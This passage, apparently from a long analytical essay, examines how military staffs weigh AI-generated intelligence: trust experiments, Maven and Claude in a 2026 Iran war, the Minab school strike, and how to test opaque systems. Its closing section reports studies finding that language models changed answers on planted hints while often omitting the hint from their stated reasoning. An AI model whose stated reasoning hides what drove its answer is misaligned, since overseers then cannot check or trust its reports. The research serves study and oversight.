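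The best defence would be to leave most decisions to people without the information. If officers with no access to the system route a hundred convoys and an informed officer changes four of them, the other 96 contain no pretence for a program to detect. The four changed routes would still need another explanation. Having software invent plausible mistakes would be riskier. Mazor et al. point out that some generative models produce samples that vary less than the data they learned from, and the same lack of variation gave away the people who pretended not to know.

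These results came from strangers clicking on squares for a small bonus, so the exact figures are weak evidence about navies. A fleet pretending not to know something involves many people and leaves many more traces than a player on a grid of 25 squares.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Hiding a warning perfectly does not help a staff that misjudges it. Researchers describe two opposite errors. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, either by following its bad advice or by failing to act because it gave no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

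*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser *Vincennes* as a case of aversion. In its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This applies directly to a system that is usually right, but it does not mean that a worse system would be safer. If one system errs 5 times in 100 and its users catch one error in five, four errors get through. If another errs 20 times in 100 and its users catch three in four, five get through. The more accurate system still does less harm, but its users catch few of its errors, so the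 staff has to rely on testing the system rather than on the alertness of the officer who reads its output.

#### Cadets at West Point

In 2024 Horowitz and Kahn published an early large experiment on military advice of this kind, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment measured both errors in behaviour by recording whether people switched to bad advice or refused good advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier sample.

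The cadets were less prone to error than the public and relied on the algorithm more appropriately. According to Defense One (2026), they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a system that was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain this, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, and the 45 percent of the 529 invited cadets who finished the survey may have been the more interested ones. The public also took the test earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Cadets received 0.1 percent of their course marks for the survey, which took most of them about 12 minutes.

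The test also lets participants look at the target before they hear the advice, so they have their own answer to compare with it. A naval staff officer who reads that submarines will attack tonight cannot see anything the machine saw, so good judgment about when to override the machine is much less useful to that officer.

#### Israeli personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, comes closer to a military decision. The researchers built a faithful replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).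 Features that explained the system's advice reduced the aversion.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published researchers' account of what appears to be the same study. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, and cautioned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

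The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise even if people trust machines just as much when lives are at stake. In the convoy example, without any exposure loss, acting is right when q exceeds L/(B + L). With B at 100 and L at 50, the threshold is one third. If an error would do more harm, so that L is 400, the threshold is 0.8. An officer who thinks human sources are right 85 percent of the time and the machine 75 percent would act on both in the first case but only on the human source in the second, with the same trust in the machine throughout.

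Whether his lower trust is a mistake depends on how accurate each source is. Officers have long experience of human sources and perhaps none of a new system, so some caution towards a source without a track record is reasonable.

### Explanations and better decisions

The Israeli result suggests that explanations make people more willing to act on a machine's advice. That is an improvement only if they become more willing to act on the right advice. A plausible explanation might make a commander surer without improving his judgment. This is a real danger because, as Hill and Blair warn, a system can give reasons unrelated to its computation.

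These figures are invented to show the difference. A system makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. Acting on a right one gains 100.

| | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total if an error loses 50 | Total if an error loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 3,500 | −6,000 |
| Explanation that only adds confidence | 56 | 14 | 4,900 | −8,400 |
| Explanation that helps users spot errors | 60 | 4 | 5,800 | 2,000 |

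An explanation that only adds confidence raises the approval rate from 50 to 70 percent for right and wrong recommendations alike. This helps when errors do little harm, because the staff had been too timid, but makes matters worse when errors are very harmful. An explanation that helps users spot errors raises approval only to 64 percent, but gives better results than the first in both cases. An experimenter who reports only how often people approved could therefore rank the explanations in the wrong order. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to include recommendations known to be wrong, as the West Point test did, and count how many people reject the right ones and how many reject the wrong ones.

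Explanations also increase the danger of exposure, because everyone who reads one learns what the enemy would have to change. None of these experiments gave participants a secret source to lose, so they measure only how people respond to the chance of error.

After a pilot study showed the need for tighter controls, researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre ran a choice experiment on AI-supported battlefield decisions. In a choice experiment, people choose between scenarios that differ in several features at once, and the analyst works out from their choices how much weight they give to each feature. If one feature were the chance of losing the source, the results would show how much accuracy officers would give up to protect it. The choices would still be hypothetical, but they would give better evidence than asking officers whether they value secrecy.

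### British officials and AI-based intelligence

Ministers and senior officials usually receive intelligence in written assessments, several steps removed from any AI output. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how they might respond to assessments that rely on AI. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

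Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, most of them intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security for 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. The officials received assessments based on the output of an imaginary but technically plausible classification system.

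The officials examined AI-based findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models whose workings people could not interpret. A few asked how the model had been trained and tested, and how well it had performed. They wanted supporting evidence from sources that people could interpret, and several favoured a formal scheme for approving models. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain them. They would use it to decide where to investigate, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

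Participants' knowledge of the technology varied widely, and those who knew more dominated the discussion. One official admitted knowing so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The group considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room.

Demanding corroboration makes sense, but as a fixed rule it would discard good warnings. Suppose the naval staff's system is right 70 percent of the time, and a patrol aircraft would see signs of submarines 60 percent of the time if an attack were coming and 10 percent of the time if not. If the aircraft sees signs, the probability of an attack rises to 93 percent. If it sees nothing, the probability falls to 51 percent. In the original convoy example, the staff should turn the convoy if the probability is above 73 percent when exposure matters, or above one third when it does not. So the staff should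 require a sighting if it has a source to protect. Otherwise it should turn the convoy either way, and a rule requiring corroboration would stop it from doing so more than half the time. The sighting must also be independent, because a second report based on the same tanker movements would make the staff more confident without giving it new information.

The exercise was a better test than an opinion survey because the officials had to discuss a particular decision. But there were only 16 of them, the system was hypothetical, and a bad choice would have harmed nobody. Hughes and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and officials have a reason to sound careful in front of colleagues. They may not use an AI finding as they said they would when a minister urgently needs an answer. Most of them probably also had little experience of AI at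 work at the time. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for assurance to fall as people became used to the technology, so these attitudes may already have softened.

Kahn and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier surveys of military samples, whose respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views on how to use and supervise it. Neither set of attitudes shows whether these people could tell a good warning from a bad one.

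#### Telling recipients that AI was used

Hughes and colleagues advise against labelling every use of AI. A label adds clutter when an analyst used AI only for a minor task, such as checking one source against another, but readers need to know when a conclusion depends on the AI output being right. Most participants thought a final report would usually need to say only that AI had played a part, because the analyst who writes it is responsible for judging the tool's accuracy. One concern was that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight and neglect the other evidence. Hughes and colleagues recommend putting the assessment in plain language, offering technical details separately to those who want them, and giving short optional briefings before important decisions.

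It also proposes a way to reduce the technical detail as a report moves up the hierarchy. The analyst starts with error rates and information about the model and its training data. The analyst then condenses these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combines them into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps determine the wording of the final judgment. British assessments take this wording from the Probability Yardstick, a standard list of phrases for ranges of probability.

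Readers of the final report then cannot recover a number they may need. On the Yardstick, "likely" means about 55 to 75 percent. The threshold for turning the convoy was 73 percent, which falls inside that range, so a staff told only that an attack is likely does not know whether to act. Such wide ranges are sensible for human judgments, which nobody can make to the nearest percent. When a system has a long tested record, passing on that record would be more useful.

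Such a record also goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found machine-learning models lost accuracy over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data drifted from the data they were trained on. A commander told that 85 percent of a system's warnings have been right therefore also needs to know when it issued them.

The study set aside attacks on the AI systems and did not consider whether a label could expose a source. Labeling a secret system's warning would tell every reader that the system exists. Without the label, readers would judge the warning by whoever had supposedly written it, as some recipients of Ultra did. An officer told only how often such warnings had recently been right could still decide whether to turn his convoy without knowing that a machine was involved, but he would have to trust whoever kept the record.

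## What is known of AI targeting systems in use

The British officials in the tabletop exercise said they would not take high-stakes action on an AI finding alone. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders used AI to help choose thousands of targets. Much of the public evidence about this comes from unnamed officials, so it is weaker than the evidence from the wartime archives, but it concerns real decisions with lethal results.

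### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military targeting. Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options for a human to approve. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar, other sensors and intelligence reports on one map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, compared the system to "Google Earth for war". White dots on the map mark objects, and each dot gives the object's coordinates, elevation and identity, and whether it is friendly or hostile.

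Officials have described the system on the record in general terms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated in a video how it moves a detected object into a queue of possible targets for military leaders to consider. He said staff had previously done this by hand across eight or nine systems. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions." In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) notes that the law holds commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

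Several unnamed people familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted the data and flagged potential targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Claude worked inside Maven. According to those reports, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past results against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike was legal.

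Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked using intelligence gathered by Claude. Claude may have proposed the targets, or only summarised reports about sites already on a list. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration had announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems, after a dispute over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military was still using Claude, and the Pentagon had six months to replace it.

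American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the 32nd day the administration claimed 11,000, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a later total of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

The public descriptions of Maven do not make clear whether the person approving a strike can see the age of each piece of information or the software's confidence level for it.

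### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

Iranian state media first reported 165 dead in the Minab strike and later 168, and some American outlets gave figures above 170. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon inquiry put the number of children killed at 123. Both of these figures could be right if about 34 of the dead were adults. The UN mission found reasonable grounds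 to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed its work.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). American databases still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) adds that an analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

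The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026, but officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about its findings described several preventable lapses. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

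Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, which fits Hegseth's general statement but is only an opinion about this strike. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude had any part in the strike. Planners working without AI might also have targeted the school, because the same database would have shown it as a military site. The software may have contributed mainly by speeding up the work and leading people to think it was checking the data.

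Adding a software check can let more errors through if it makes staff less careful. Suppose staff working alone catch 80 percent of outdated records and the software catches 50 percent. If the two checks are independent and the staff stay careful, together they catch 90 percent. If the staff relax and catch only 30 percent, the total falls to 65 percent, less than the staff caught alone. If the staff relax and the software has no such check, the total is 30 percent. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter, so the earlier version may have had little or no such checking.

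An explanation would probably not have helped either. A true explanation from Maven, that the database listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, would have sounded convincing. The approver needed the date of the listing or a recent photograph. Protecting a source was also no reason to hold back, since Iran knew where its bases and schools were. In the convoy inequality, E was close to zero and all the harm came from the loss from a wrong output.

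### Whether people have time to check

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer can approve a target without having had time to check that the system identified it correctly.

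The number of strikes alone does not make checking impossible. If each check takes 20 minutes, 28 officers working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. The American military could assign that many officers, but it bought the software partly to need fewer people. The Decoder cites a Georgetown University study in which an Army artillery unit with a team of 20 did work that had previously taken 2,000 staff. Some of the people no longer needed might have noticed errors.

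Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed an even larger gain. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for an earlier war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. At 60 hours a week, that is 3.6 minutes per target. Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not say how much checking his figure includes. If the figure is roughly right, the planner can have done little more than read the screen. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the planner would seldom have questioned what it showed.

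The time available for checking also depends on the kind of target. A missile launcher may move within the hour, so staff have to check it quickly or not at all. A building can be checked months before a war, and the school at Minab had looked like a school for years. More time on the day of the strike would have helped only if the officer had used it to look at recent images or had been able to find the analyst's 2019 note.

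### Early Maven in Somalia

Maven had been in use for years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examines what happened in Somalia after the system arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017. It uses records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

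| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concluded that no evidence supports advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He did not conclude that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which he thought made its role almost impossible to establish.

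Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths would have occurred without any change in accuracy. Maven may still have contributed to those 35, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. The remaining 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but the evidence for this is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap that size more than a quarter of the time.

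The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026) notes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes from then on. The change came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period contains about 15 months under strict rules and nine under looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the months after December 2017 would better separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules, though with fewer strikes.

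The counts have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The collectors therefore changed during the second period, and a more thorough search would have raised the count even if nothing else had changed. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The study's minimum figures add up to 104 for just four years, so it seems to count some less certain incidents or later additions. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria like Airwars' risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States.

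A list of the strikes that used Maven would allow a much better comparison between strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. The military may not have such a list. Airwars (2026) and the Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that those strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But a spokesperson told the investigators that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, the military cannot calculate the system's reliability from its own strikes either.

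One case from Syria shows why a record of a targeting system's performance would need to be detailed. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The strike killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and said that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was about who was in it. A system could therefore score well at detection even if many of the strikes based on it were mistaken.

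### Lavender

The Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known earlier case. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' account of Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that officers had approved strikes after about 20 seconds, spent mainly confirming that the target was a man. A check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 percent of the time.

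At an error rate of 10 percent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours. The check would have caught a mistake only if the system had marked a woman. The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

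In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), Manson says American officials thought that in Gaza Israel had not broken the laws of war but had leaned towards autonomy much further than the United States ever had. The reported pace of work in Iran may have narrowed that difference.

### Evidence that strikes exposed a source

There appears to be no public case of an AI-assisted strike exposing a source, and there is no documented case of a commander refusing one to protect the system. Some opponents have adapted to AI, but in the known examples they had other reasons to do so or learned about the system in other ways.

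Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers during the war in Ukraine. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it hard for computer vision software to recognise the aircraft. The tyres disrupt the pattern the software detects. They are cheap, and anyone who knows that the enemy uses image recognition can try them without having traced a particular strike to its source.

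In July 2024 Reuters reported that fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had given up mobile phones in combat areas and gone back to pagers and couriers after Israeli strikes had killed several commanders. The group suspected that Israel was tracking the phones, which Israel could have done with or without AI. The change did not make the fighters safe, because Israel had arranged to sell Hezbollah pagers containing explosives and set them off that September.

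In 2021 the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, published a book under his initials about building a machine to produce targets. According to +972, it listed signs that would raise a person's score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. A militant who read it could have left the group and kept the same phone to lower his score. The signs would also become less reliable in a war even if militants did not react to the book, because civilians who flee their homes often change phones and addresses too.

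Secrecy would hide most cases in which a strike exposed its source, if they existed. The system's owner classifies which strikes used AI, or may not record it. An opponent who works out how the system finds his men gains by staying quiet and feeding it false signals. Even if he openly changes his habits, he may be reacting to drones or informers instead. Strikes withheld to protect a source are even harder to find, because they leave no wreckage or relatives asking questions. Journalists and monitors such as Airwars learn of strikes mainly through the people they hurt, so the public record covers errors much better than withheld strikes.

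The owners have not tried to hide Maven's existence. Stanley demonstrated it in a public video, and a Palantir spokesperson has called it critical to deterrence. Maven can deter only enemies who know about it, so E may even be negative for the system's existence. The feeds and the patterns that trigger a recommendation are still worth hiding, and the Americans, unlike the British with Ultra, can try to protect them while advertising the system.

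### Hundreds of strikes a day

American forces hit more than six times as many targets on the first day in Iran as they are alleged to have struck in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived. On average, militants in Somalia had almost five days to think about each strike before the next, while Iranian investigators had less than 90 seconds on that first day.

A large number of strikes makes it harder to tell what lay behind any one of them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a spy is reporting the location of hidden bunkers. On a quiet day, a strike on one of these bunkers might be ten times as likely if there is a spy, which would raise his suspicion to about 34 percent. On a day with 1,000 strikes, some will hit hidden bunkers because of satellite images or luck. If the strike is only 1.5 times as likely with a spy, his suspicion rises to about 7 percent.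 The other strikes now help hide the source, as the Ninth Air Force's attacks on similar targets near the ammunition factories did.

The more strikes there are, the easier it is to see what they have in common. Suppose 10 percent of the enemy's military sites use a radio network that the attacker secretly reads, and that reading it raises their share of the sites hit to 15 percent. After 20 strikes, an enemy investigator would expect two such sites by chance and find about three, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. After 1,000 strikes, he would expect 100 and find about 150, while chance alone would rarely give more than 120. He would still have to think of testing that network and collect the data while under attack. He would also have to rule out that sites on the network were hit more often because they were more important. An enemy with good records could do this analysis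 after the war and use the result in the next one.

Axelrod and Iliev's model gives another reason to use sources freely at the start of a war. After the first strikes, the enemy will probably change frequencies and disperse forces, whatever prompted them. An unused source is then about as likely to be lost as a used one, so the expected loss from exposure, w(P − S)V, falls towards zero. The opening assault on Iran fits this reasoning, but no public evidence shows that the planners followed it.

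Mass use also spreads the loss from exposing a source over more strikes. The source is lost only once, however many strikes it supported, while the losses from error grow with every wrong strike. If a campaign will expose a source worth 6,000, the exposure loss is 60 per strike over 100 strikes, or 6 per strike over 1,000. With B at 100 and L at 50, as for the convoy, the reliability needed to justify each strike falls from 0.73 to 0.37. A commander who followed this rule in the larger campaign could approve strikes that were wrong six times in ten. If a wrong strike can kill a school full of children and L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.96 in the smaller campaign and 0.91 in the larger one.

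## How to test a system whose reasoning cannot be inspected

A reliability threshold such as 0.91 is useful only if the staff knows whether its system meets it. When the system's reasoning cannot be inspected, the staff has to judge this mainly from how often the system has been right.

### What a track record can prove

If a system has an error rate of f, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − f)^n. When it does get them all right, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is the value of f that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n.

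After 300 cases without an error, a staff can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. A single error among the 300 raises that upper limit to about 1.6 percent, and the staff would need about 475 cases in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 percent.

The more harm an error would do, the longer the record needs to be. With B at 100 and L at 1,000, the 0.91 threshold allows an error rate of about 9 percent, which 33 straight successes would establish. With L at 10,000, the error rate has to be below 1 percent, which takes 300 straight successes to establish. A system that issues one warning a week would need almost six years to reach that number.

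Shorter records are weaker evidence of reliability. A system with a true reliability of 0.73, just at the threshold for turning the convoy, has a 17 percent chance of being right in at least 17 of 20 warnings. A commander who hears that a system was right in 17 of its last 20 warnings may therefore overestimate it by treating it as 85 percent reliable.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the same tanker movements set off all 300 warnings, the record is closer to one long test of one pattern, and it provides little evidence of how the system would perform on a night when the tankers stay in port.

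Accuracy is a misleading measure when the event is rare. If submarines attack on 1 percent of nights, a system that never warns anyone is right on 99 percent of nights. Consider instead a system that warns on 95 percent of the nights when an attack is coming (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 95 percent of the others (its specificity). Over 10,000 nights, it gives 95 correct warnings for the 100 attacks and 495 false alarms on the 9,900 quiet nights, so only 16 percent of its 590 warnings are true.

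In the inequality, q is that 16 percent, because the staff decides only when a warning arrives. Turning the convoy is then worth 16 − 42 = −26, so the staff should ignore the warning even if exposure does no harm. If submarines attacked on 20 percent of nights, the same system's warnings would be right 83 percent of the time, and the staff should turn the convoy. Reliability measured in a busy season therefore overstates the value of a warning in a quiet season.

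At the 1 percent base rate, q would reach 0.73 only if false alarms occurred on no more than about 0.35 percent of quiet nights. By the 3/n rule, the staff would need about 860 quiet nights without a false alarm, or well over two years, to be confident that the rate was that low.

### How action and secrecy spoil the record

All of this assumes that someone can mark each output right or wrong. Nobody can do that for a convoy that changed course on a warning, because nobody knows whether it would have been attacked on its original route. The system will look perfect or useless depending on whether the staff counts voyages without an attack as successes or false alarms. Enemy records might show after the war which warnings were right.

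The staff could score only the warnings it ignored, but these differ from the ones it acted on. Suppose it acts on 60 warnings that look plausible, of which 80 percent are right, and ignores 40 that look odd, of which 50 percent are right. Scoring only the ignored warnings would give a reliability of 50 percent, which is too low to justify turning a convoy, but the warnings it acts on are 80 percent reliable, which is high enough.

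*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, about 90 percent of the denials of coverage that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so nobody could calculate the error rate across all denials from the appeals alone. It could be far below 90 percent and still be very high.

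An enemy who learns of the system can also make its past record worthless. In Bils and colleagues' model, the share of true messages fell from 96 percent to 60 percent after the listener struck. To catch such a fall, a staff can decide in advance to suspend the system if, for example, at least two of any five consecutive warnings prove false. A given group of five would trigger this rule 1.5 percent of the time at 96 percent reliability and 66 percent of the time at 60 percent. The rule works only if the staff can tell whether each warning was true, which was the problem with the convoy that turned.

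### Sealed predictions

One way to test such a system is to write down each prediction, seal it, and score it later. The prediction has to name the event, the place and the period, because a warning of "increased activity" can fit almost anything. Someone outside the operations staff should keep the file, so that nobody can remove the failed predictions.

If the staff publishes a fingerprint of each prediction, as Anthropic did with software flaws, it should first add a long random string to the text. Without that string, if there are only a few hundred possible warnings, an enemy could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. The staff should also publish a fingerprint every night, whether or not the system issued a warning. Otherwise the enemy could tell from the dates when the system had reacted, and the staff could later reveal only the successes.

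Sealing a prediction does not help to score it if someone acted on it, so the staff has to leave some warnings unused. It should choose these at random so that they resemble the ones it uses. In the convoy example at a reliability of 0.95, leaving a warning unused loses 92.5 − 60 = 32.5 on average, and leaving ten unused loses 325. If all ten proved right, the staff could be 95 percent confident that the system's reliability was above 0.73. But few commanders would agree to let ten convoys sail towards submarines that the staff had reason to expect.

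The test sacrifices much less when the decision is close. In the version of the die game where the source is right seven times in ten, withholding a warning gives up 1.92 at a roll of 6 but 0.52 at a roll of 4. A staff that is already holding back to protect its source also gets test cases without any further loss. But a source that is reliable on minor events may not be reliable on major ones. An enemy may hide his most important operations more carefully, as the Germans did before their Ardennes offensive of December 1944, when they kept the plan off the radio.

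Alternatively, the staff can run a new system silently before anyone acts on it, which lets them score every prediction without exposing the source. In the die game, with w at 0.9 and persistence at 0.8, a silent year reduces the value of the source by 28 percent. That loss matters a lot in wartime but little for a system bought years before it is needed.

Staff can also test the system on old data, which exposes nothing and takes little time. But the system may have learned from records written after the events, in which case its output is recall rather than prediction. Only predictions sealed before the events happen rule this out.

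### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If that text reflected how the model reached its answer, staff could use it to check a warning without waiting for the model to build a track record.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

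Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 41,832 runs with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. Acknowledgment was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9 percent).

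The exact rates depend on the method used to classify the text. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

Which text the staff reads also matters. A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' private working but in only 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, interprets this gap as a sign that the two texts diverge on a large scale. The first figure is probably too high, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Still, staff who receive only the finished answer lose much of the evidence.

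Other tests check whether the reasoning changes when the answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared runs in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning in pairs that reached the same conclusion. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. Any of the others might have given a commander much the same argument for holding course as for turning the convoy.

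Some researchers think the hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, a model has to say whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it reasons that the coin will sink and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it reasons that the flowing mercury will carry the coin and answers yes. The text never mentions the professor, but the steps have changed and the new answer follows from them. A reader could check those steps for errors but would not learn why the model took them.

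The omission is serious for a staff worried about planted information. Suppose an enemy's false report has produced one warning in ten, and the model's reasoning mentions such a report 40 percent of the time when it was decisive. If the reasoning behind a warning mentions no such report, the staff should still put the chance that one produced the warning at about 6 percent. With a model that mentions decisive reports 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Reading the reasoning is worthwhile, but how much it helps depends on how often the model mentions what was decisive, which the staff has to measure for its own model.

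### What auditors gain by looking inside

Auditors can also study the numbers inside a model as it works, an approach called interpretability. Researchers test whether this helps by giving models a secret fault and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

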